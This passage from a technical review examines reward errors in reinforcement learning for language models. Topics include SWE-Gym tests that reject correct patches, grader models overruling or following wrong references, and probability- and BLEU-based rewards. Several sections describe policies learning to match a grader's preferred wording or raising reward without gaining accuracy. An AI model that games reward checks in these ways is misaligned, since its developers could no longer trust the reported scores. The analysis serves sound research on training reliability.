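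The audit found flaws in 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts, and for 810 the two witnesses failed the same test. About half of the verdicts involved behaviour that the issue didn't request. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices were each a factor in about a fifth. The witnesses seem to have been otherwise competent patches, since 98% passed every test of existing behaviour.

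Running a witness proves that a test is sensitive to a detail, but someone still has to judge whether the witness is correct. One example is a task from the medical-imaging library MONAI. According to the issue, a function adds an unwanted dimension to arrays that have none, because it makes a call that also adds a dimension to plain integers. The hidden test includes the integer 5, so a patch that fixes only arrays fails, and the two models disagreed about whether it should.

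Two of the researchers checked a sample of assertions without knowing the models' verdicts. They agreed that 33 of the 45 assertions the models had flagged tested something that neither the issue nor the code determined. Among 30 unflagged assertions, one researcher objected to three and the other to one. The 55% figure is therefore probably somewhat high. If the models were wrong about a quarter of the flawed tasks, the true share would be about 40%.

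Flawed tasks are more common among those that the policy can't solve. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each task eight times, and drew a training set of 512 tasks that it had either never solved or solved only sometimes. Of the 77 never-solved tasks, 57 (74%) had a flaw that the researchers couldn't repair, compared with 85 (20%) of the 435 sometimes-solved tasks. The gap remained when they replaced the two models' judgments with labels that people had given SWE-Gym tasks in an earlier project, with shares of 61% and 21%. In the researchers' own check, both checkers agreed with the flags on all eight assertions from never-solved tasks, but on only 25 of the 37 from sometimes-solved ones.

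The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, found a similar pattern with a simpler method, in which an agent explores the code, runs commands and rates each task as a whole. Low-quality tasks were much more common among the tasks a model never solved than among those it usually solved. In some low-quality tasks, the instructions referred to a private Slack discussion, or the tests required output that reproduced a spelling mistake. Measured against human labels, the agent was more reliable at judging whether the instructions were clear (its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 90%) than whether the tests matched the instructions (at most 81%).

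Developers sometimes save tasks that a model fails eight times out of eight for later in training, because the tasks look hard and the policy will be stronger by then. In SWE-Gym, a stronger policy would still fail most of these tasks unless it happened to choose the same unstated details as the original programmer.

### Why filtering by pass rate keeps the errors that steer training

Developers often drop tasks that the policy never solves. In the 512-task set, this would remove 57 of the 142 flawed tasks (40%). But those tasks already had almost no effect on the policy, because under GRPO it learns nothing from a group in which all eight samples get zero reward.

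Zhang and colleagues traced the flawed tasks through three training runs, which produced 3,840 groups of eight samples. Rewards differed within 2,365 of these groups, so those groups could change the policy.

| Flawed tasks | Share of all tasks | Share of groups with differing rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Never solved before training (57) | 11.1% | 0.9% |
| Sometimes solved before training (85) | 16.6% | 19.5% |

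Dropping the never-solved tasks would therefore remove only 4% of the groups through which flawed tasks affected the policy. Some training methods instead discard any group in which all rewards are equal. This doesn't help either, because a test that accepts some correct patches and rejects others produces mixed rewards, and the filter keeps those groups.

A task from the data-analysis library pandas shows what the policy learns from such a group. The task is to make the function `read_json` warn users that it will stop accepting JSON text directly, but the issue doesn't give the warning's text. The hidden test requires the two sentences the original programmers wrote, the second of which is "To read from a literal string, wrap it in a 'StringIO' object." In one group, all eight samples added a warning. Two reproduced the required wording and passed, while four others failed only because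 their wording differed. Those four received the same negative advantage as the two samples that failed for other reasons. The update therefore made the original wording more probable and the four other workable patches less probable.

To find out how common this is, the researchers disabled the flagged assertions and reran the tests on patches that had received no reward. They could disable every flagged assertion in 20 of the sometimes-solved tasks. On these tasks, 153 of 515 unrewarded patches (30%) passed. Of the 49 groups with differing rewards, 26 contained at least one of these newly passing patches. The 20 tasks may not be typical of all 85, because some assertions are easier to disable than others.

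Never-solved tasks can occasionally mislead the policy too. One task in moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing, is to split long lists of accounts into pages. The tests also require paging for a second list that the issue doesn't mention. Over two training runs, 30 of 40 samples did what the issue asked and failed only the test of the second list. The only sample that earned a reward had paged both lists, so the only group that affected the policy rewarded doing more than the issue requested.

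### Does training on repaired tasks help?

Zhang and colleagues repaired tasks much as Dan and colleagues did, by adding the missing requirement to the issue. Another task from moto concerns an attempt to remove a permission that doesn't exist. According to the issue, the library should raise a particular error, as Amazon's service does. The test also requires the error message to be "No policy is associated with the given resource." Qwen3.5-9B solved the original task in none of eight attempts, and in seven of eight after the researchers added one sentence giving the message.

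Across 154 repaired tasks, the average number of successful attempts out of eight rose by 2.1. It didn't change on 92 unrepaired tasks that the researchers remeasured. This supports the audit's verdicts, but a repair can also make the task easier. In one case, the tests called an internal function directly, so the added requirement had to name the function, which also gave away where to make the fix.

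Most flawed tasks were not repaired successfully. The researchers removed 471 that no change to the issue could fix, often because a test required a private name. They attempted repairs on 588 tasks and accepted 184. They rejected any repair that showed signs of leaking the solution, and required each repaired task to pass the whole audit again.

For the training comparison, the researchers built four sets of 512 tasks. The original set came from SWE-Gym after some basic screening, and the audited set matched it in size and difficulty. A filtered set replaced the original set's never-solved tasks with tasks that the model sometimes solved. The last set was the audited one with extra tests to catch wrong patches. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B three times on each set, with a different random seed each time, and tested the results on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 638 from the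 repaired SWE-Bench Pro. The scores below are averages over the three runs:

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, filtered by pass rate | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

The audited set beat the original by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. Individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but when the researchers averaged the two benchmarks, all three audited runs improved more than any original run. If the choice of set made no difference, this would happen by chance about one time in twenty. That is decent evidence for a modest effect, but three runs are too few to measure its size precisely.

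The result for the filtered set is less certain because one poor run accounts for its low average. Its average gain over the base model was 0.9 points, compared with 1.4 for the original set and 3.9 for the audited one, but the poor run fell 5.7 points below the base model on SWE-Bench Pro. Without that run, the filtered set would look slightly better than the original, though still worse than the audited one.

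On 100 separate tasks that the researchers used to monitor progress, average scores for the original and audited sets stayed close for the first 40 of 80 training steps, then diverged. The original set's score had peaked at 52.5% at step 30 and fell to 48.0% by the end, while the audited set's finished at 53.0%. One would expect this pattern if wrong rewards gradually made the policy worse.

The policy may have improved because it met fewer misleading rewards or because it had more hard but fair tasks to learn from, and Zhang and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects. A correct patch could pass the never-solved tasks in the audited set. As the policy improved, those tasks contributed 6.9% of the groups with differing rewards, compared with 2.6% for never-solved tasks in the original set. The experiment also doesn't show that repairing tasks is better than removing them, since only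 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a repaired issue.

The study covers one model, one training method and one collection of tasks. The benchmarks used for the final scores, particularly SWE-bench Verified, may also reject correct patches. Zhang and colleagues assume that this affects all the training sets equally, but a policy that has learned to guess the original programmers' choices might do better on such tests. If so, the comparison would understate the benefit of auditing.

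Other teams have reported gains from filtering, but their evidence about what caused the gains is weaker. When the Qwen Team trained a model on tasks that its judge had approved, scores improved on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro but not on SWE-bench Verified.

Liu and colleagues studied a larger set of 17,861 tasks from three collections, all of which had passed the standard check with the reference fix. They had an agent write plausible wrong patches for each task and run the tests on them. The tests were too loose on 5,351 tasks (30%), meaning that a wrong patch earned full reward. On another 4,028, the tests were too restrictive or checked something other than the issue. The agent rewrote the issues for a further 1,233 tasks to state what the tests required. Tests therefore demanded something unstated, or checked something other than the issue, on about 29% of the tasks. This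 figure is hard to compare with the much higher 55% that Zhang and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues gave each task a single label, so a task labeled as having loose tests could also have an assertion that was too strict. They also used different collections and didn't look for an alternative fix to every suspicious assertion.

The team trained Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller model, on 7,500 tasks that had passed the audit. At every point of comparison, it scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than the same model trained on 7,500 tasks that the audit had rejected. This difference overstates what a developer would gain by filtering, because 42% of the tasks in an ordinary sample would have been good. The team's longest run on the audited tasks reached 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.0% for an earlier run on one unaudited collection. The two runs scored the same on the old version of SWE-Bench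 Pro, and the run on audited tasks scored slightly lower on the new version. Most of the comparisons rest on a single run.

Developers can also avoid the problem by writing new tests. In *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents remove working features from existing programs and write a description and tests for each missing feature. If the description requires a type of error but not its wording, the tests check only the type. An agent then reviews every assertion for restrictions that the description doesn't support, and rejects the task if a test can't work without a private name. A model trained on 3,000 of the finished tasks scored higher than one trained on 8,000 unfiltered tasks on all three of the team's evaluations. With the full set of 5,545 tasks, the advantage was 4.6 points on one outside benchmark and 0.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. The filtering also removed leaked solutions,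 unstable tests, and tasks that were too easy or too hard, so these gains aren't due to fairer tests alone.

### Stricter tests can help too

Tests that reject correct patches often accept wrong ones too, and loosening them could make this worse. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,854 different patches that had passed the tests on the tasks they audited. At least 26% were wrong, meaning a short script exposed something the patch had broken. They turned these scripts into new tests for 143 of the 512 tasks. Training with the new tests lowered rewards on those tasks by about 13 points but did not detectably change the final scores.

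Liu and colleagues got a different result. They strengthened tests they had found too loose on 4,889 tasks, then compared training on those same tasks with the old and new tests. The model trained with the stronger tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the one trained with the old tests never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. The results may differ partly because Liu and colleagues changed the tests on every task, while the new tests of Zhang and colleagues caught only about a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample from training. Scores on SWE-bench Verified can't show which result is right, because its tests also accept some wrong patches.

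In both experiments, the researchers added only checks they could justify from the issue or from established behaviour. The pandas test checks wording strictly but can still accept a patch that breaks something else. Making it fair would mean removing the wording check or stating the required wording in the issue, and perhaps adding checks elsewhere.

### Rewarding resemblance to the reference patch

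Running tests requires a working copy of each project, which is expensive to build. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, avoided this by comparing the policy's patch with the reference patch as text. A response in the wrong format earned −1. Any other response earned a similarity score between 0 and 1 from a standard Python function, which computes

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

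where M is the number of characters in matching stretches of the two texts and T is their combined length.

The score depends little on what a program does. If the reference line is `return a + b`, where `a` and `b` are numbers, the equivalent `return b + a` scores 0.83, while the incorrect `return a - b` scores 0.92. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage the policy from exploring different solutions that work equally well.

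Even so, the method worked better than this example suggests. Given the files that needed changing, the trained 70-billion-parameter model fixed 34.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with a single patch. A version trained on worked examples instead fixed 29.6%. The untrained model fixed 5.4%, mostly because it rarely produced edits in the right format. Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for an exact match with the reference patch and 0 for anything else, which gave the policy less to learn from than partial credit for resemblance. Real patches vary too much for exact matches to occur, so the average reward was still close to zero at the end of training.

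Later work found limits to this approach. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), textual similarity scores below 0.5 were an unreliable guide, and training worked better when a language model judged whether the two patches had the same meaning. *Satori-SWE* (2025) reports that a reward for matching text reduced syntax errors but didn't improve the model's reasoning.

### Why contest problems are easier to grade

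A contest problem normally states exactly which outputs are acceptable. If it accepts several, a checker (also called a special judge) can test each program's output. For example, a problem may ask for an order in which to complete n tasks when some must come before others. There can be as many as n! valid orders, too many to store, so the checker reads the program's output and confirms that no task comes before one it depends on.

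*CodeContests+* checked the tests in the original CodeContests collection on 10,166 problems, using programs that the contest sites had already marked right or wrong. On more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. Missing checkers were one cause, and invalid test inputs were the other. The collection's developers had created inputs by altering existing ones, and about a third of the altered inputs broke the problem's own rules, for instance by including a circular dependency where the problem forbids one. Such inputs could make even a correct program crash or print nonsense.

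Replacing the tests and adding checkers helped training. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with the new tests solved 81.2% of medium problems on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, compared with 78.6% for one trained with the old tests. The gains on easy and hard problems were about one percentage point each. Zhang and colleagues cite a second project, HardTestGen, as evidence that contest tests with fewer errors improve reinforcement learning.

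The same remedy wouldn't work for pylint-4551, where the developer has to change either the issue or the test. Contest checkers also need testing, since language models now write many of them. In *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), a model reviewed model-written checkers for 700 problems and corrected any faulty ones, which raised their pass rate by 27.5%.

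## How are free-form answers graded when they differ from the reference?

A contest problem can come with a program that tests any valid output, but nobody can write such a program for every question answered in words. Developers usually use a model to grade these answers. The best model graders judge about nine in ten short text answers correctly. Two methods that need less computation instead measure how much probability the policy assigns to the reference, or how many words the response shares with it. Neither reliably distinguishes a correct paraphrase from a contradiction, yet policies trained with them have improved about as much as policies trained with a separate grading model.

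### How accurate are model graders?

Yan and colleagues tested graders on 2,000 responses, half of which human annotators had marked correct and half wrong. Of the 500 responses with free-form text answers, GPT-4o judged 90.8% correctly, and Qwen3-32B, the best grader, judged 92.6% correctly. Very small models did much worse. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters judged 53.6% correctly, barely better than guessing. Text answers were harder to grade than numerical ones, of which Qwen3-32B judged 97.6% correctly.

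The rule-based library Math-Verify scored 8.6% on the text answers. A program that rejected everything would have scored 50%, so every answer the library couldn't parse was probably counted as a grading error. The result confirms that a mathematics checker is useless for prose, but it is little help in estimating how many correct answers the library would reject.

Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five good model graders had split three to two. GPT-4o had the highest overall accuracy on this set, at 72.6%. That is barely better than rejecting every response, which would have scored 70.9% because 709 of the 1,000 were wrong.

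These accuracies don't separate false negatives from false positives. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined both using a different benchmark, also called *VerifyBench*, with about 4,000 expert-level science questions. Models trained specifically for grading were usually more accurate but rejected more correct answers, while general-purpose models accepted more varied answers but also more wrong ones. Grading these questions requires knowing, for example, that "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" are the same substance.

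The main advantage of a model grader is its knowledge. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues) reports that strong models agree closely with human evaluators when they have a reference answer. But this knowledge causes trouble when it conflicts with the reference.

### What happens when the grader disagrees with the reference?

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave graders deliberately wrong references. They took about 3,450 questions from four collections and replaced each reference in two ways. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same collection, such as Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, such as "glaciers" where the original reference was that Iceland consists of volcanoes.

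GPT-4o then wrote one response with the original answer and another with the substitute. Thirteen graders judged both responses against both references. A grader that follows its reference should accept "Mowgli's main enemy is Bing Russell" when the reference is Bing Russell, and reject it when the reference is Shere Khan.

Nearly all the graders were accurate with the original references but much less accurate after a random swap. On NQ-Open, a collection of questions people typed into Google, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96.5% to about 59%, while GPT-5's fell by less than three points. The table shows both drops in percentage points.

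| Collection | GPT-4o, random swap | GPT-4o, plausible swap | GPT-5, random swap | GPT-5, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 37.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| SciQ (science) | 48.7 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| PopQA (mostly people) | 27.1 | 10.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| FreshQA (facts of varying age) | 32.8 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

The plausible swaps are probably the better guide to ordinary training data, because a real answer key rarely gives a film actor as the answer to a question about a tiger. A human grader might also balk at that answer. GPT-4o still lost between 8 and 22 points on the plausible swaps.

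Lee and colleagues make a good case that the graders' own knowledge caused the drop in accuracy. The drop almost disappeared when they replaced a reference with the grader's own answer, so the graders could follow a changed reference when it matched their own answer. Drops were larger when the substitute was a famous person, and smaller for questions about facts that change quickly, where a model is probably less confident in its answer.

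Better instructions helped only a little. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its drop on NQ-Open from 37.3 to 22.5 points. Asking it to reason step by step helped with plausible swaps but increased the drop on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning changed a correct verdict to a wrong one after a random swap. In all 50, GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge over the reference. In the Mowgli case, it wrote that the reference was incorrect and the answer should be Shere Khan.

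Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of current model graders, but their results for GPT-5 suggest otherwise. The three graders trained to reason before answering had the smallest drops on NQ-Open, at 2.8, 7.2 and 14.6 points, while the other ten lost between 24 and 37. The smallest of the three graders still lost 40 points on SciQ, so this training doesn't always prevent large drops.

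### Should a grader follow a wrong reference?

Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with the reference, even when the reference is false. A developer who wants to train a truthful policy may prefer a different result. The next table shows how often three graders accepted each response on SciQ after a random swap:

| Grader | Accepted the false answer that matched the reference | Accepted the true answer that contradicted it |
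|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |

GPT-5 followed the false reference almost every time, so in training it would have rewarded the policy for repeating the error. Qwen-2.5-72B often ignored the reference and accepted the true answer. That would be better for the policy, but it gave Qwen a low score in the experiment. GPT-4o rejected nearly everything, so it would mostly have left the policy with no reward to learn from. Lee and colleagues didn't train any policies, so these effects on training are inferences from the graders' verdicts.

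A grader that always follows the reference answer will repeat any errors in it. If the grader instead overrules the reference whenever the two disagree, it is grading from its own knowledge, and the reference adds little. This matters most on questions the grader can't answer itself, where the reference is most useful. If the policy and the grader learned the same misconception from similar training data, a grader that overrules the reference would reward that misconception. Such a grader would also reject correct answers about events after its training ended.

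Whether a grader should follow the key or overrule it depends on which is wrong more often. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of questions and the grader's own answer is wrong on 20%, never on the same question. They disagree on 25% of questions, and the grader is wrong in four out of five of those cases, so it should follow the key. On very hard questions, the key can be wrong more often than the grader. In the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, defective questions and references far outnumbered the model's own mistakes, so it would have been reasonable for a grader as capable as that model to overrule many of those references.

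A developer can also set aside the questions where the grader's answer differs from the key and have someone check them. This is slower, but it avoids rewarding a known error or letting the grader's answer replace the key.

### When the response gives more detail or answers another reading

A correct reference answer can still be a poor guide to which other answers are correct. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), Chae, Yeom and colleagues collected 876 questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, and used the agency's official answers as references. GPT-4o answered the questions and also marked each answer right or wrong. Two of the researchers then rated answers themselves, with the relevant laws to refer to.

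GPT-4o's verdicts matched the human ratings for 88.3% of the answers. Another 10.8% were false negatives, which GPT-4o rejected but the raters considered correct, and 0.9% were false positives, which it accepted but they considered incorrect. The raters considered 72% of all the answers correct, so GPT-4o rejected 15% of the correct answers. The raters considered more than a quarter of the answers it rejected to be correct.

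Chae and colleagues found that when GPT-4o rejected a response that human raters accepted, the official answer was usually short and the response gave more specific details. In one case, a person had asked whether vehicle ramps open to the outside air need fire detectors. The official answer was that such a ramp may be exempt as a place where outside air flows in, and that the details are a matter for the local fire station. The response listed all eight exemptions in the technical standard, including the relevant one. The human raters accepted it, but GPT-4o rejected it.

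This example is less clear-cut than it looks, because a list that also covers bathrooms and press factories doesn't tell the person which exemption applies to a ramp, and a strict examiner might want a direct answer. The instructions also told the grader to check that a response was "sufficiently comprehensive" relative to the official answer, and elsewhere Chae and colleagues mention rejections of answers that were correct but not specific enough. There is good evidence that GPT-4o was stricter than people, but only weak evidence about why.

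Other correct responses fail because the question has more than one fair reading. "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" could refer to the Rolling Stones' recording, on which Merry Clayton sang, or to their tours, on which Lisa Fischer sang the part. If the reference is Lisa Fischer, a response that names Merry Clayton gets no reward, although both answers fit the question.

In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,832 real search questions, more than half of them ambiguous. They graded each model's answers against one randomly chosen reading of the question, then against any reading that annotators had listed. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 59.1% on the first measure and 75.6% on the second, so grading against a single reading rejected about 22% of the answers that fitted a listed reading. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 40.1% to 52.4%.

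Accepting any reading can also be wrong. A person who asks about the tour wants the name of the touring singer, and Baan and colleagues treat the higher score as an upper bound that doesn't account for what the user meant. But when a training question doesn't specify the intended reading, the policy has to guess. Rewarding correct guesses teaches the policy which reading the dataset's annotators happened to choose.

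### Rewarding the probability of the reference

Some researchers avoid judging the response at all. In *VeriFree*, the method that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, the policy first writes out its reasoning. The training program then inserts the reference answer where the policy's own answer would go, and calculates how probable the policy considers it. For a question x, reasoning z and reference y*, the reward is

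$$R_{\text{VeriFree}} = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

where π_θ is the probability that the policy assigns. This is called a reference-probability reward.

The formula follows from ordinary exact matching. If the policy wrote thousands of answers after the same reasoning, and a checker gave 1 to each exact copy of the reference and 0 to everything else, the average reward would be the probability of the reference. VeriFree calculates this average directly instead of estimating it from a single answer. Zhou and colleagues prove that this reduces noise in the training signal without changing the expected update.

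The proof assumes that only one string is correct. Suppose that after some reasoning the policy gives the reference wording a probability of 0.3 and an equally correct paraphrase 0.6. The policy answers correctly 90% of the time, but its reward is 0.3.

A low reward does no harm by itself, because the update depends on how samples compare. VeriFree subtracts the average reward of the other samples for the same question:

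$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Now suppose a second sample's reasoning leads to the reference wording with probability 0.5, the paraphrase with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.4. It is correct only 60% of the time, but its reward is 0.5. If these are the only two samples, the better reasoning gets an advantage of −0.2 and the worse reasoning gets +0.2, so training would favour the reasoning that is wrong more often.

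This reversal happens only because the two samples use the reference wording for different shares of their correct answers. If both had used it for a third of them, the reward would have been 0.3 for the better reasoning and 0.2 for the other. For a short answer such as a number or a name, the choice of wording may depend little on the reasoning before it. Zhou and colleagues trained only on references shorter than seven tokens (words or pieces of words), which probably made the problem less severe.

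The policy can also increase its reward without becoming more accurate. In the first example, switching entirely from the paraphrase to the reference wording would raise the reward from 0.3 to 0.9. A second part of VeriFree's update encourages this switch by making the reference itself more probable. Zhou and colleagues report that the average probability of the reference rose along with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test (correlation 0.82). This suggests that the policy learned more than wording, although any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated.

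Training with VeriFree worked at least as well as training with a model grader. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 59.8% on MMLU-Pro before training, 65.9% after training with a small model as the grader, and 67.2% after training with VeriFree. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the two methods did about equally well.

This comparison has two limitations. The model-grader version also deducted up to half a point of reward when an answer differed in length from the reference, so it too discouraged correct answers that looked different. Multiple-choice tests also can't show whether a policy has become worse at expressing an answer in other words.

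### Averaging the probabilities

Longer references are a problem for VeriFree because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one unexpected word can bring it close to zero. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a three-token reference. If the probabilities are 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.0063. Raising the first to 0.05 is a small change, but it multiplies the product by five, while the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55.

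RLPR therefore uses the average. It also subtracts the average that the policy gives to the reference with no reasoning at all, so that easy or predictable references don't earn reward for nothing:

$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i} p_i, \qquad \hat{r} = \text{clip}(r - r', 0, 1)$$

Here p_i is the probability of the i-th token of the reference, |y*| is the number of tokens, and r′ is the average without reasoning. The clip keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

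Averaging the probabilities of the reference's words, instead of multiplying them, raises the reward when the policy prefers a synonym, but also when it prefers a wrong word. Suppose the reference is "It falls by half", and the policy would write "It drops by half". It might give "falls" a probability of 0.02 and each of the other three words 0.9. The average is 0.68, while the product is about 0.015. But a policy that would write "It rises by half" could give the reference the same probabilities, and would then also get 0.68, before the subtraction, for the opposite answer. This happens because the method measures only how probable the reference is, not what the policy would have written instead.

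Yu and colleagues report that the average tracks answer quality better than the product does, and that it gives high rewards to answers close in meaning to the reference. Training with the average also gave better results. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions and tested it on seven benchmarks. RLPR scored an average of 53.6%, compared with 52.6% for a rule-based checker, 52.0% for a model grader and 49.4% for VeriFree. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, RLPR beat the rule-based checker by nearly four points.

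The difference between RLPR and VeriFree can't all be due to averaging, because RLPR also subtracts the baseline and drops questions on which the samples' rewards barely differ, and the two methods used different training questions. RLPR's advantage over the model grader is small. Still, a reward that can't detect contradictions trained a policy at least as well as a grader that reads the answer, perhaps because few answers contradict the reference while otherwise matching it this closely.

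### Counting shared words

An older method compares the response itself with the reference, word by word. BLEU, a score that researchers developed for machine translation, counts how many of the response's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in the reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right)$$

Here p_n is the share of n-word sequences that match, w_n is its weight, and BP is a penalty for responses shorter than the reference. Like RLPR, BLEU can't distinguish the two answers in the earlier example. "It drops by half" and "It rises by half" each share the same three words with "It falls by half", so they get the same score.

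Word overlap gave misleading scores in the fire-safety study. When Chae and colleagues supplied the relevant laws, Qwen3-8B's answers scored 39.0 on ROUGE-L, a similar measure of overlap, and GPT-4o's scored 26.5. But the model grader accepted only 18% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 59% of GPT-4o's. The grader was GPT-4o itself, which may have raised its own acceptance rate, but the human raters also accepted most of the GPT-4o answers they checked.

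Despite this, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, found that BLEU works well as a reward for general instructions, such as writing tasks. They first tested BLEU on 889 prompts for which people had chosen the better of two responses. With five references written by language models, BLEU agreed with the human choice 74.2% of the time. Two large reward models trained on human preferences agreed about 76% to 78% of the time, and choosing the longer response agreed 65.1% of the time.

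They then trained three models on 5,000 prompts with one reference each. The table shows average scores on four tests of instruction following:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

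BLEU came close to the reward model on the larger Qwen model. On Llama, BLEU slightly beat the reward model, but plain imitation did better than both. Human evaluators rated the outputs of models trained with BLEU and models trained with the reward model about equally.

A crude score can work here because GRPO needs only a rough ranking of the samples for one prompt. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a user asks for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and English. A response with the right figure, 6.1 billion, scores 0.18, and one with wrong figures scores 0.10. Both scores are low, but the better response still gets the positive advantage. Over many prompts, a ranking that is right about three times in four may be enough.

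These results measure what people prefer, not whether an answer is correct. BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because equivalent expressions share few symbols. Scores that account for meaning may also do better on prose. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, people preferred responses from policies trained with PrefBERT, a small model that scores free-form answers, over responses from policies trained with traditional metrics.

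### Does it help to store more reference answers?

If one reference is too narrow, an obvious remedy is to store several. In the VeriFree example, a reward equal to the combined probability of both wordings would be 0.9, which is how often the policy is right.

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of adding alternative correct answers to the references for 12,000 mathematics problems. They had a trained 8-billion-parameter model answer each problem many ways and added the answers that passed Math-Verify. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with the expanded references did slightly better on four mathematics benchmarks than one trained with the originals. Zhou and colleagues describe the lack of such alternatives as a minor limitation of their method.

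The test was probably too easy to be conclusive. Mathematical answers are short, and many have one usual form. The added alternatives were also limited to those Math-Verify could recognise, so other correct forms were left out. The result is weak evidence about answers written as sentences, which people can rephrase in far more ways.

BLEU scores based on one reference from a strong model agreed with human preferences more than 72% of the time, and using five references added at most about two percentage points. The quality of the reference made a larger difference. Agreement fell to 60.9% with references from a model with half a billion parameters, worse than always choosing the longer response. Reference length also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro's references were about 4.5 times as long as the responses, and agreement was only 69.5%.

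Accepting every listed reading made a much larger difference in the study by Baan and colleagues, raising Gemini's score by 16.5 points. This gain came from a change in grading, and the study did not train a policy on the broader references. But it suggests that extra references are most useful when the correct answers differ in content. A model grader can usually recognise another wording of "Lisa Fischer", but if it follows the reference, it will reject "Merry Clayton" until someone adds her name.

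## What does rejecting correct answers do to training?

Rejecting correct answers usually slows learning without reversing it. Whether the policy catches up depends on how long training lasts and whether the policy can switch to answers the grader accepts. Graders that also reward wrong answers do more damage, and so do wrong reference answers.

### One group of eight samples

Suppose the reference answer to a problem is 1/3 and the policy draws eight samples. Two write 1/3, two write 12/36, and four are wrong. A fair grader gives four rewards of 1 and four of 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. If the grader rejects 12/36, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43. Under GRPO, the advantages change as follows:

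| Samples | Fair grader | Grader that rejects 12/36 |
|---|---|---|
| Two that write 1/3 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Two that write 12/36 | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| Four wrong answers | −1.00 | −0.58 |

Training now discourages wrong answers less than it should, but it still favours correct answers overall. The four correct samples average +0.58 and the four wrong ones −0.58, a gap of about 1.15, compared with 2 under the fair grader. The policy still learns to solve the problem, but more slowly, and it also learns to write the answer as 1/3.

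On an easier problem, all eight samples might be correct. A fair grader would give them all the same reward, and the group would have no effect. If the grader rejects two of the eight for their form, those two get an advantage of −1.73 and the other six get +0.58. That update has nothing to do with solving the problem, because the samples differ only in the form of their answers.

On a harder problem, only one of the eight samples might be correct. With a correct grader, that sample would get an advantage of +2.65, among the largest possible in a group of eight. If the grader rejects it, all eight rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

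### How often a solved problem gives no reward

Xu and colleagues measured how often correct answers were rejected while training Qwen2.5-7B on their 5,000 hard problems. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct sample on 50% of the problems, but when language models re-examined the samples, that share fell to 35%. The 15% difference, three in ten of the problems Prime Verifier had counted as unsolved, consists of problems the policy had solved at least once without getting any reward.

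The gap narrowed later in training. The policy may have learned which forms Prime Verifier accepts, or it may have solved each problem more often, so that at least one sample was accepted. Most of the losses came at the start, on hard problems where a correct sample is rare and most useful.

The gap is probably smaller on an ordinary training set. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, drew eight samples from a small Qwen model for each of about 25,000 problems from three common mathematics collections. With exact string matching, all eight samples got the same reward on 67.0% of the problems. With the most flexible of four rule-based checkers, the share was 64.8%. Better rules would therefore have restored a training signal on only about 2% of the problems. Most of the other problems with identical rewards gave no signal because they were too hard or too easy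 for the model. However, the comparison misses any correct answer that none of the four checkers could recognise.

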